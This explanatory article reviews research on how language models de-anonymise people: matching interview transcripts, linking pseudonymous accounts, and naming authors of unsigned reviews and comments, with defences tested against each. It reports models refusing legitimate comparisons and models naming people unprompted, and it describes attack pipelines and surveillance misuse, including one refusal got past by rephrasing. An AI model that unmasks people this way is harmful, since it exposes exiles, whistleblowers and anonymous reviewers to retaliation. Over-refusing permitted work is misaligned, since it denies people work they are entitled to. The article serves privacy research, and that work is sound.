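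| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The last column is more relevant to an interviewee than the average, since an attacker can choose the model.

Masking did little because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period. It also worked poorly on real interviews. When Li and colleagues masked the 53 interviews they had matched, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of them.

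Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the facts. Someone who "ran a rescue centre for donkeys" is just as easy to look up as someone who "managed a donkey sanctuary". However, the masking and paraphrasing in this test together changed only 1.5% of the characters, so the test is weak evidence about more thorough rewriting.

For the learned redaction, Wen and Li used earlier attacks to identify risky phrases. They gave GPT-5.4 Mini each transcript, the facts about its subject, and the attackers' searches and findings, and had it mark the phrases that had revealed the person's identity. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, on these examples, excluding the 143 test transcripts, so that it could mark phrases in new transcripts without seeing an attack.

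The trained model found only 52% of the text that GPT-5.4 Mini had marked, which helps explain why many people remained identifiable. It also removed six times as much text as Presidio, so some of its advantage may come from deleting more. The rewording tests suggest that choosing the right phrases also matters, since rewording the marked phrases protected people nearly as well as paraphrasing the masked transcripts, with fewer changes. Wen and Li have not yet tested the method on other groups of people or on attackers whose searches did not contribute to the training data.

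Replacing details with false ones worked slightly better than redacting them and changed far less text. It defeated every attacker on 44 of the 143 transcripts. In the others, a passage that had been left unchanged often revealed the original fact. Some reasoning models also detected that a false detail contradicted the rest of the interview, treated it as a transcription error and kept the right candidate.

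This protection has two drawbacks. The model making the replacements had a list of true facts about each person, which a publisher may not have. The published interview would also contain falsehoods, and a researcher studying how nurses use AI can't work with transcripts that describe some of the nurses as teachers. Wen and Li did not measure how useful the transcripts remained after any of the treatments.

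The privacy instruction produced the lowest average identification rate, but its results varied the most across models. GPT-5.6 Terra with maximum reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody with the instruction, while Llama 4 Maverick identified people slightly more often with it (47.6%) than without it (42.7%). Some models withheld the name but revealed nearly everything else about the person. In 58% of the answers that named nobody, the model still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for the user to find the name with another search. In 37% of those answers, the name had appeared in the search results, so anyone with access to the search record could read it.

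More fundamentally, this instruction has to go into the attacker's own model. A publisher cannot attach it to a transcript, and an attacker who runs a downloadable model can leave it out.

### Identification during ordinary analysis

All these attackers set out to identify someone. But an analyst who only wants to compare two datasets may still learn someone's name if the model matches the records and reports what it finds. Ko and colleagues created InferLink to test for this.

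Each case has two small tables of invented records, one anonymised and one not. Each table has ten rows, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of information, two of which are distinctive enough to reveal the match. In one example, the first table contains a shop's purchase history and the second contains anonymous product reviews. The researchers kept the tables the same and varied the request:

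- An ordinary request asks whether customers who write reviews also spend more.
- An open search asks whether any customer appears in both tables.
- A targeted search asks for the anonymous record of a particular customer.

The table shows how often each model identified the person who appeared in both tables, averaged over 60 cases for each request.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
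| Ordinary | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Open search | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Targeted search | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 made the match in about three quarters of the cases where nobody had asked for it. GPT-5 made it in only 13% of the ordinary tasks and still scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing them. A model can therefore usually do the work without identifying anyone, even though Ko and colleagues deliberately chose questions that require both tables.

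InferLink's test is much easier than matching real records. A company's customer files contain thousands of people, many of them similar, and may have no one in common with the anonymised data. The test data is also in columns rather than free text. InferLink therefore shows that models sometimes identify people unprompted, but it can't show how often they do so when asked to summarise interviews.

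An organisation analysing its own data, unlike an outside attacker, has good reason to keep a privacy instruction in place. In Ko and colleagues' test, adding one reduced identification during ordinary requests to 5% for o4-mini, zero for GPT-5 and 7% for Claude 4.5. Their scores for completing the task fell by between 0.05 and 0.10. In targeted searches, Claude 4.5's score fell much further, from 0.99 to 0.45, because it also refused legitimate comparisons. Such refusals would make work harder for a fraud investigator who needs to know whether a customer is posting fake reviews.

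## Linking pseudonymous accounts across websites

Before language models, matching thousands of people across two datasets usually required data arranged in columns, like InferLink's records. Forum posts aren't arranged this way, which helped protect people who write under a pseudonym (a lasting username that isn't their real name).

### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. Netflix said it had removed all identifying information and left only ratings and dates.

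In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) measured how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. For each film the attacker knows about, their method gives points to every record that contains the film with a similar rating and date. Each film is weighted by 1 ÷ log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The method picks the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores vary). Otherwise it reports no match.

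With just eight of a subscriber's film ratings and their dates, an attacker could single out that subscriber's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without any dates, an attacker who listed eight films the subscriber had rated, all outside the 500 most popular, and got six right could still single out 84% of subscribers.

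In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves. To try to identify real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov turned to the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where users rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site restricted automated copying, so they checked only a few dozen users. Two matched a Netflix record, by margins of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while the margin for nearly all the others was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the matches, and the sample is too small to show how many subscribers were exposed. One of the two matched Netflix records included ratings of films about politics, religion and gay life, which suggested opinions that the public IMDb ratings did not.

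Such a match can do lasting damage because, once an attacker has linked a film history to a name, any new account that discusses the same films could be traced to that name.

The Netflix method works because both websites record a film, a star rating and a date in the same form. A forum comment might say only that the rooftop fight saved an otherwise dull film. It has no star rating, the film's title may appear only in someone else's comment, and it doesn't say when the writer saw the film. To use the method on thousands of such comments, someone would first have to turn them into rows of data, which language models can now do.

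### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues followed the outline of the Netflix attack but used language models for most of the work. Their system takes a target profile and a large set of candidate profiles, then either picks the candidate most likely to be the same person or abstains. Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented school bus driver, posts under different usernames on a gardening forum and a forum for parents.

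A model extracts the clues by reading each account's posts and summarising what they reveal about the writer. For Reddit accounts, the summary can be a list of traits that are distinctive and likely to last, such as a town, a profession, an illness or an unusual hobby. The model leaves out temporary facts, such as looking for a job. The summary of Ruth's gardening account might be "school bus driver, has twins, grows dahlias, lives in Alder Falls".

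The search stage converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "drives a school bus" is close to "transports pupils for the district". Software can compare these numbers quickly enough to pick the 15 or 100 most similar candidates out of tens of thousands.

A model then reads this shortlist and reasons about which candidate is the same person, because the right account is often near the top of the list but not first. In two of the experiments, a stronger, more expensive model then checked the chosen pair. It read only one candidate per target, which kept the cost down.

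Calibration means working out which matches to trust. The simpler way is to ask the model for a confidence score and accept only matches above a cut-off. The alternative is a tournament, in which a small model compares two proposed matches at a time and picks the more plausible one. After 15 rounds, this produces a ranking of all the matches. A tournament needs many targets, so it is no use to someone trying to expose a single person.

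### From an account to a name

In Lermen and colleagues' simpler attack, an agent searched the open web to identify 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. A model first summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and software projects that would directly identify the user. It left in employers, universities, colleagues' names and local businesses. The agent named 226 of the users at 90% precision.

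The agent did less well on Reddit. Among 25 academics whose usernames had revealed their real names, it correctly identified 13 and misidentified five, a precision of 72%. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get comments on their CVs, it correctly identified nine and misidentified one. Many of these 36 discussed general software questions without mentioning an employer or a project, which left the agent little to search for.

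This kind of test can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. It also gives only one pair of figures for precision and recall, so it can't show how one changes with the other. The four-stage system allowed Lermen and colleagues to study both the separate contributions and this trade-off.

### From a name to an account

To test the opposite direction, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. The owners had also linked the two accounts themselves, and a model again removed the links and other direct identifiers.

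| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Search alone often found the right account but gave little indication of which matches were correct. The reasoning stage raised recall at 99% precision about tenfold.

The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it looks. It represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones, so a few more errors could change it substantially. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same precision and number of accounts, and they don't explain the difference. Even at 33.0%, the system identified about 325 people with very few errors.

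The older method's 0.1% is a weak baseline. Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it from film ratings to 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people but could not separate those matches from its errors. The researchers did not test conventional methods of comparing writing style, which might have done better.

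Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 accounts and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these and other results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers the success rate by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating this trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The second figure assumes that the trend holds for a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any tested.

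### Films as the only clue

To compare more closely with the Netflix attack, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in r/movies, the largest film forum, and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as r/horror. They treated each user's posts in r/movies as one account and the posts in the smaller forums as another. A model turned the comments into reviews, each with a film title, a date and a rating estimated from the tone. The system had no other information about the users.

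| Films mentioned in both sets of posts | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The overall figures are low because almost half the users had only one film in common between their two sets of posts. The researchers excluded users with no films in common. The 48.1% figure applies to only 2.5% of users, but it shows how quickly the risk grows as someone repeats more of the same information in two places.

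Even with ten shared films, the attack did much worse than the Netflix method with eight ratings. A rating estimated from a comment's tone is less exact than a star rating, and someone may discuss the same film months apart. The Netflix task was also easier because the known ratings came from the record the attacker was trying to find.

### Old and new halves of one account

Some people abandon an account and start again under a new name. Lermen and colleagues imitated this by splitting Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half. They discarded a year of comments in between so that the two halves wouldn't mention the same news events or passing circumstances. Every user had been active for at least three years and had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves to their later halves in a pool of 10,000, 5,000 of which belonged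 to other users.

The full system found 67.3% of the matches at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The Netflix method, which used only the list of forums where each person had commented, found 0.4% and 0.2% at the same precision levels. At 99% precision, search alone found 16.0% of the matches. Choosing from a shortlist raised this to 20.3%, and the tournament raised it to 38.4%.

Lermen and colleagues estimate from tests with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates that recall would be about 35% at 90% precision with a million candidates. They call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. The measured results alone show that a new username and a year without posting give limited protection to someone who keeps writing a lot about their life.

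### When most targets have no match

In the matching results so far, every target had a counterpart among the candidates. A company that compares its customer list with a forum's users will find that many customers have never posted there.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)A)

- π is the share of targets that have a match among the candidates.
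- T is the true match rate, the share of those targets for whom the system picks the right account. This is the same as recall.
- F is the false match rate, the share of those targets for whom it picks a wrong account.
- A is the false alarm rate, the share of targets *without* a match for whom it picks any account at all.

Suppose that T is 0.5 and F is 0.05, and that an attacker has 100,000 targets. The rates are invented.

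| π | A | Correct matches | Wrong account, though a match exists | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 50 | 990 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 32% |

If everyone has a match, false alarms can't happen. If only 1% of 100,000 people do, a false alarm rate of 1% applies to the 99,000 without one and produces almost twice as many false alarms as correct matches. Cutting the rate to 0.01% raises precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, to 89%, but if matches are 100 times rarer, precision falls to 32%. An attacker can usually reduce false alarms only by raising the cut-off for accepting a match, which also discards correct matches.

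Lermen and colleagues used this calculation to estimate 9% recall at 90% precision when one target in 10,000 has a match. It applies to the version without the tournament, since a tournament makes the result for one target depend on the others. For the formula to give 90% precision when matches are that rare, the system must have raised no false alarms among roughly 5,000 targets without a match. But a system whose actual false alarm rate was 0.06% would also have about a one in 20 chance of raising none, and its precision would be about 1.5%.

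The difficulty mainly affects mass attacks. For someone who knows that a former partner posts on a particular forum, π is close to 1, and they can rule out most candidates using facts that no stranger would know.

### People who were not hiding

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users, who seldom link their accounts to LinkedIn. The model that removed the identifiers also left in the names of employers and coworkers, which someone trying to hide would probably not mention. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other users, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them.

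Even if they are right, precision would not carry over, because it also depends on the number of correct guesses. Suppose everyone has a match but people are more careful, so T in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while F stays at 0.05. Precision then drops from 91% to 67%. An attacker who knew this could raise the cut-off, but would need similar people with known identities to find the right level. The agent's results also give some reason for doubt, since its precision was 90% on Hacker News and 72% for the Reddit academics, although five errors are too few to prove much.

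Splitting one account in two avoids relying on people who make their names public, but the person who wrote both halves wasn't trying to keep them separate. A teacher who uses a separate account to discuss addiction might avoid mentioning their school, town or hobbies there. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently on separate platforms, but argue that the method's success in several settings with different weaknesses suggests that it generalises.

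The matching experiments are reasonable evidence about ordinary users, who seldom plan what to reveal. They are weaker evidence about whistleblowers or activists, because none of them selected people who were trying to keep two accounts separate. I expect recall to be much lower for people who are trying, but we can't tell from these experiments how much lower.

Memorisation could also have inflated the results. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models' training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. Their main evidence that memorisation doesn't fully explain the results is that more reasoning raised recall at 99% precision, from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn experiment and from 1.4% to 2.8% in the film experiment.

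This evidence is fairly weak. More reasoning made no real difference in the LinkedIn experiment at 90% precision, and extra reasoning may also help a model use what it has memorised. Iyyer (2026) reports in *Frontier models need only one text* that Claude Fable 5.2, without web access, named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, and that accuracy depended on reasoning effort and on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training. A model that recognised a user this way could match two halves of the same account without comparing their contents. The experiment with old and new halves is less open to this problem, because the matching model saw only lists of traits, which should be harder to recognise than the original comments.

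Lermen and colleagues add that memorisation doesn't reduce the threat, since models train on many social media platforms. This is true for accounts in the training data, but it doesn't help predict the risk for a new account that no model has trained on.

However, the experiments used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed, so an attacker today could probably do better on the same accounts.

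### Cheaper identification and documented misuse

The models rely on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, and the main change is the price. Searching for the 338 Hacker News users cost one to four dollars per profile, or at most $1,352 in total, which works out to between $1.50 and $6 for each correct name. These figures exclude the work of building the system and finding out which names are wrong. An investigator who needs hours for each account has to choose targets carefully, but an attacker who spends only a few dollars on each can try everyone who has criticised a company or posted in a particular forum, and accept that many attempts will fail.

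Other researchers can't repeat the work exactly. Lermen and colleagues withheld the web agent, the matching code and the data to avoid helping attackers, but published the main prompts for the experiment with old and new halves. Wen and Li's tests on interviews independently support the claim that agents can find names on the web, but those tests did not involve linking accounts.

Governments already use language models for related work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a single Chinese office using an AI assistant replaced many teams of analysts who gathered intelligence on religious affairs, and it produces thousands of investigations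 a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile phone operators' data. Iranian users had Claude build a malicious browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks.

None of the cases Axios describes involved linking pseudonymous accounts through their writing. A government that can demand phone records or infect a browser has more reliable ways to identify someone. The cases suggest that cheap analysis attracts surveillance agencies, but they are weaker evidence that agencies link accounts by comparing writing.

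*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises a commentary by three researchers at Citizen Lab, a group that investigates digital surveillance, on Anthropic's findings. They describe how an AI assistant can combine scattered posts, public databases and organisations' websites into reports on exiles' contacts, politics and whereabouts. They caution that the findings cover only what one company could detect over a short period, and do not show that such reports led to physical attacks. Such findings would probably not include someone who used a private model to expose one person's account.

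### Limiting access to posts

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly software can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to assemble a pool of 89,000 profiles. They would do much less to protect someone an attacker has already singled out, because reading one person's posts looks like ordinary browsing.

They also come too late for many existing posts. The Reddit comments that Lermen and colleagues split into old and new halves came from archives that anyone can download. Platforms can't recall those copies, and deleting an old comment removes it only from the website.

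Companies that run language models could watch for attempts to expose people and train their models to refuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because each step of their attack looks like a harmless request to summarise, search or rank text. In one of the surveillance cases, Claude refused to write a surveillance report but produced guidance naming 10 civilians after the user rephrased the request. Anthropic banned all the accounts involved in these cases, but Mali's government then ran its system locally with other models.

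Removing identifiers from the posts wouldn't solve the problem either. In the LinkedIn experiment, a model had already removed the names, links and usernames, and the system still matched people by their careers and interests. If a platform removed those details too, its users would have little left to read. The film results suggest that users can help keep two accounts separate by not discussing the same subjects in both, but they may have opened the second account to discuss one of those subjects.

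## Naming the author of a single unsigned text

Linking two accounts takes a long history of posts, but many people who want anonymity leave only one text, such as a peer review, a complaint about an employer or a tip to a newspaper. If the text contains no personal details, redaction software would not change it. An attacker can still try authorship attribution, which relies on the writer's style and on what the writer chose to say.

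### Stylometry

Stylometry measures writing style, usually by counting words. Its best-known success was with the *Federalist* papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Scholars agree on who wrote most of them, but *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* lists 12 that either Hamilton or Madison could have written. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to choose between the two.

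Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words such as "by", "of" and "this", which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate on any topic. One of the most useful was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. Words such as "war" did not help, because their frequency depends on the subject. Sentence length did not help either, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words per sentence and Madison 34.59, according to Time magazine.

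As a simplified example, suppose a disputed 2,000-word essay doesn't contain "upon". At their usual rates, Hamilton would use the word six times on average in an essay of that length, and Madison 0.33 times. If the word occurs at random, the chance of it not appearing is e^(−6), or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−0.33), or 72%, for Madison. Its absence therefore favours Madison by 289 to 1. Each further word multiplies the odds, as long as the words are independent. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers.

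The same calculation shows why short texts are difficult to attribute. In a text of 200 words, the absence of "upon" would favour Madison by only 1.8 to 1. More candidates also make the task harder. Choosing between two people takes one bit of information, while choosing among 100,000 takes about 17.

In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to identify authors among 100,000 bloggers. Earlier work had been limited to about 300 authors, according to Narayanan's blog post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The software compared three posts from one blog with the rest of that blog and with all the others, looking for habits such as writing "since" rather than "because" (an example from Narayanan's interview with WNYC Studios). It picked the right blog about 20% of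 the time. When it answered only if its confidence was high, over 80% of its answers were correct, but it identified just 10% or so of the blogs.

This kind of attack can only name people whose writing the attacker has already collected. Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* reports that the bloggers averaged 20 posts each. Someone trying to trace an anonymous complaint would have to guess who might have written it and then find enough signed text by each suspect.

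Language models remove most of that work because their training data already includes a large part of the web. The blog post *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) describes how its writer unmasked people on a discussion forum in 2023 by exporting a small group's posts and writing custom software to compare them. By April 2026, the writer could paste a paragraph into a model and ask it to guess who wrote it.

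### One text and no list of suspects

That post responded to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had pasted 125 words from an unpublished essay into Claude Opus 4.7. *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* reports that the model named Piper as the most likely author. Piper has published a great deal under her own name, so the result is weak evidence about less prolific writers.

More systematic tests gave mixed results at first. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked who wrote it. The answers were so sparse and inconsistent that Gloire and Mitra switched to offering the models five candidates.

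In December 2026, Iyyer and eleven colleagues published results showing that the newest models can often name a text's author without a list of candidates. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, a confidence score and a list of clues with quotations. The model had to answer even when unsure, and it had no web search or writing samples.

Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, a team member who had been a program co-chair of the conference, ran this test alone, with an ethics board's approval, so that the rest of the team never saw the reviews.

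| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Papers on language technology (any co-author) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
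| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model in this test, scored between 2% and 8% on every set. The ICML scores allow for small differences such as a missing middle name. If only exact matches count, Fable 5.2's score falls from 55.5% to 50.2%.

Someone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could also use the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Daumé gave Fable 5.2 this list for 2,000 of the reviews, and its success rate rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%. The model picked the right name about nine times out of ten when the reviewer was on the list. A list of candidates still helps a great deal, and an attacker can get one for many anonymous texts. An employer who receives an anonymous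 complaint, for example, has the staff directory.

### Recognising the writer without having seen the text

The usual objection that a model may have seen the answer in training doesn't apply to the ICML reviews, since neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. The journal reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments were public, but they appeared after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so that model can't have trained on them.

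The case against leaked answers is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such dates don't always cover the last stages of training. Even so, it did better on the private reviews than on Reddit comments or stories, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

The models have probably seen other writing by the same people. ICML reviewers are machine learning researchers, who tend to put their papers online freely, and their reviews discuss the same subjects in much the same language. The 55% is good evidence about academics who review in their own field, but not about a nurse who writes anonymously about a hospital.

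### Trusting a confident answer

An attacker can ignore the names a model gives with low confidence. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 27% of the public texts. It gave a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who kept only those answers would have the right author for about 22% of all the texts, losing a fifth of the correct names. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more made up 0.3% of all answers. DeepSeek's confidence scores were much less useful, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were right.

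Another check is to ask the model the same question several times. Fable 5.2 judged each of the Reddit comments five times and gave the same username every time for 404 of them. It was right about 310 of these, or 77%.

Even a consistent, confident answer doesn't prove authorship, because models can imitate people they can identify. Iyyer and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and asked the same model who had written them. Among 166 users whom it was familiar with and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the fakes to the user being imitated 45% of the time. Someone could use such imitations to make an innocent person look like the author of a leak.

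Text length matters, as it does in stylometry. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have had better-known authors. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, so the results provide little evidence about the one-line remarks that fill most forums.

### Style, subject and self-citation

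Some reviewers reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so removing these citations would protect few people. The researchers give this comparison only for the journal reviews and the papers, so it doesn't show how much self-citation contributed to the ICML result.

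A model might also guess an author just by knowing who works on a subject. To test this, the researchers took 34 recent papers that AI-detection software judged to be written by people. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right 76% of the time.

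The difference was larger for journal reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself, compared with 2% from the title and abstract of the paper under review.

These tests show that the general topic isn't enough to identify an author, but they don't isolate the effect of style. A full review also reveals the reviewer's preferred methods, the earlier work they know and their objections. In one successful case, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's description of themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and a specialist view on economic growth and happiness. The only stylistic evidence it cited was British spelling with slightly non-native syntax.

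Explanations for correct names tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier work, while those for wrong names more often described the format of the review. This suggests that correct identifications relied heavily on content. However, a model may identify the writer first and then generate a justification. Rewriting the texts gives better evidence, because it changes the style and keeps most of the content.

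### Who is exposed

On Reddit, users who had posted more faced a much higher risk. The table groups the comments by how many posts and comments the user had made in the same forum over a year.

| Earlier posts and comments | Comments tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
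| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Active users also supplied more of the comments, which raises the overall figure. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 31% of comments but identified only 26% of users even once. Accuracy also varied by forum, with 79% of comments correctly attributed in one for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. The researchers suggest that developers may train more heavily on programming forums to improve their models' coding.

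Fiction followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there.

The best predictor of whether a model could identify a writer was its own rating of how familiar it was with that person. The researchers gave each model a name or username, without any text, and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which users it could identify than the users' posting activity. An ICML reviewer's number of papers or citations was only weakly related to successful identification.

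People can check their own exposure by asking several models about their name, but a low familiarity rating doesn't guarantee safety. Gemini 4 Argon rated few Reddit users as familiar, and more than half of the comments it identified came from users it hadn't rated that way.

More reasoning put more people at risk of being identified. The researchers tested 442 Reddit comments at different levels of reasoning effort and compared results for the same accounts at the lowest and highest levels. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, the success rate rose from 8.4% to 44.2%. It rose by 8.0 percentage points for unfamiliar accounts and hardly changed for very familiar ones, which the model already recognised about nine times out of ten. Reasoning seems to help a model recall what it has only partly learned, as it does with obscure facts. The slightly familiar group had just 19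 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also improved most on such accounts.

For Reddit comments, the models named usernames, which don't necessarily identify a person. Reddit already shows the username next to each comment, so recognising it does no harm in itself. It could harm someone who posts from a second account, or sends an unsigned text elsewhere, if their main account reveals who they are.

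The test doesn't measure that danger well, because most of the comments came from forums where the user had posted before. Fable 5.2 named the writer of only one of the 47 comments from users who hadn't posted in the forum in the previous year. Someone who opens a second account to write about a new subject may therefore face a risk much lower than 31%. But some of those 47 comments may have come from users who had posted little anywhere, which would also have made them hard to recognise.

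### Refusals and deletion

Models rarely refused to name an author when the researchers used the API, the interface through which software sends requests. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. When the researchers sent the same comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model gave no answer for 323.

A plainer prompt increased the difference in refusals between Claude Code and the API. When asked which Reddit user had written a comment, Fable 5.2 refused 443 times out of 500 through Claude Code and 77 times through the API. The refusals usually cited the risk of naming the wrong person and almost never mentioned the writer's privacy. An attacker can avoid most refusals by paying for API access, but the same model can refuse far more often than it does through the API.

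Refusals could matter more here than for the interview transcripts, where two downloadable models were among the best attackers. A model can match an interview to a staff page if it searches the web well, but to recognise a writer without search, it must have learned a great deal about that writer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had not learned enough, but it is one of the cheaper downloadable models, and a larger one might do better.

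Writers can do little about what models have already learned. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data, but it doesn't remove them from existing models.

### Rewriting to hide the style

The obvious way to disguise an author is to have another model rewrite the text. Iyyer and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. They produced two versions of each text and averaged the results.

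| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Published journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers on language technology | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

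Rewriting protected the unpublished reviews most, but they came from only six people, two of whom wrote most of them, so the result may depend on a few strong habits of style. It protected papers and stories least. A paper describes its authors' own research, which a paraphrase has to keep. Famous writers also stayed recognisable. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

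The researchers didn't report how well Fable 5.2, their strongest model, did on the rewritten texts, and they didn't run this test on the ICML reviews. A reviewer who relies on paraphrase today could therefore face a better attacker than either model in the table.

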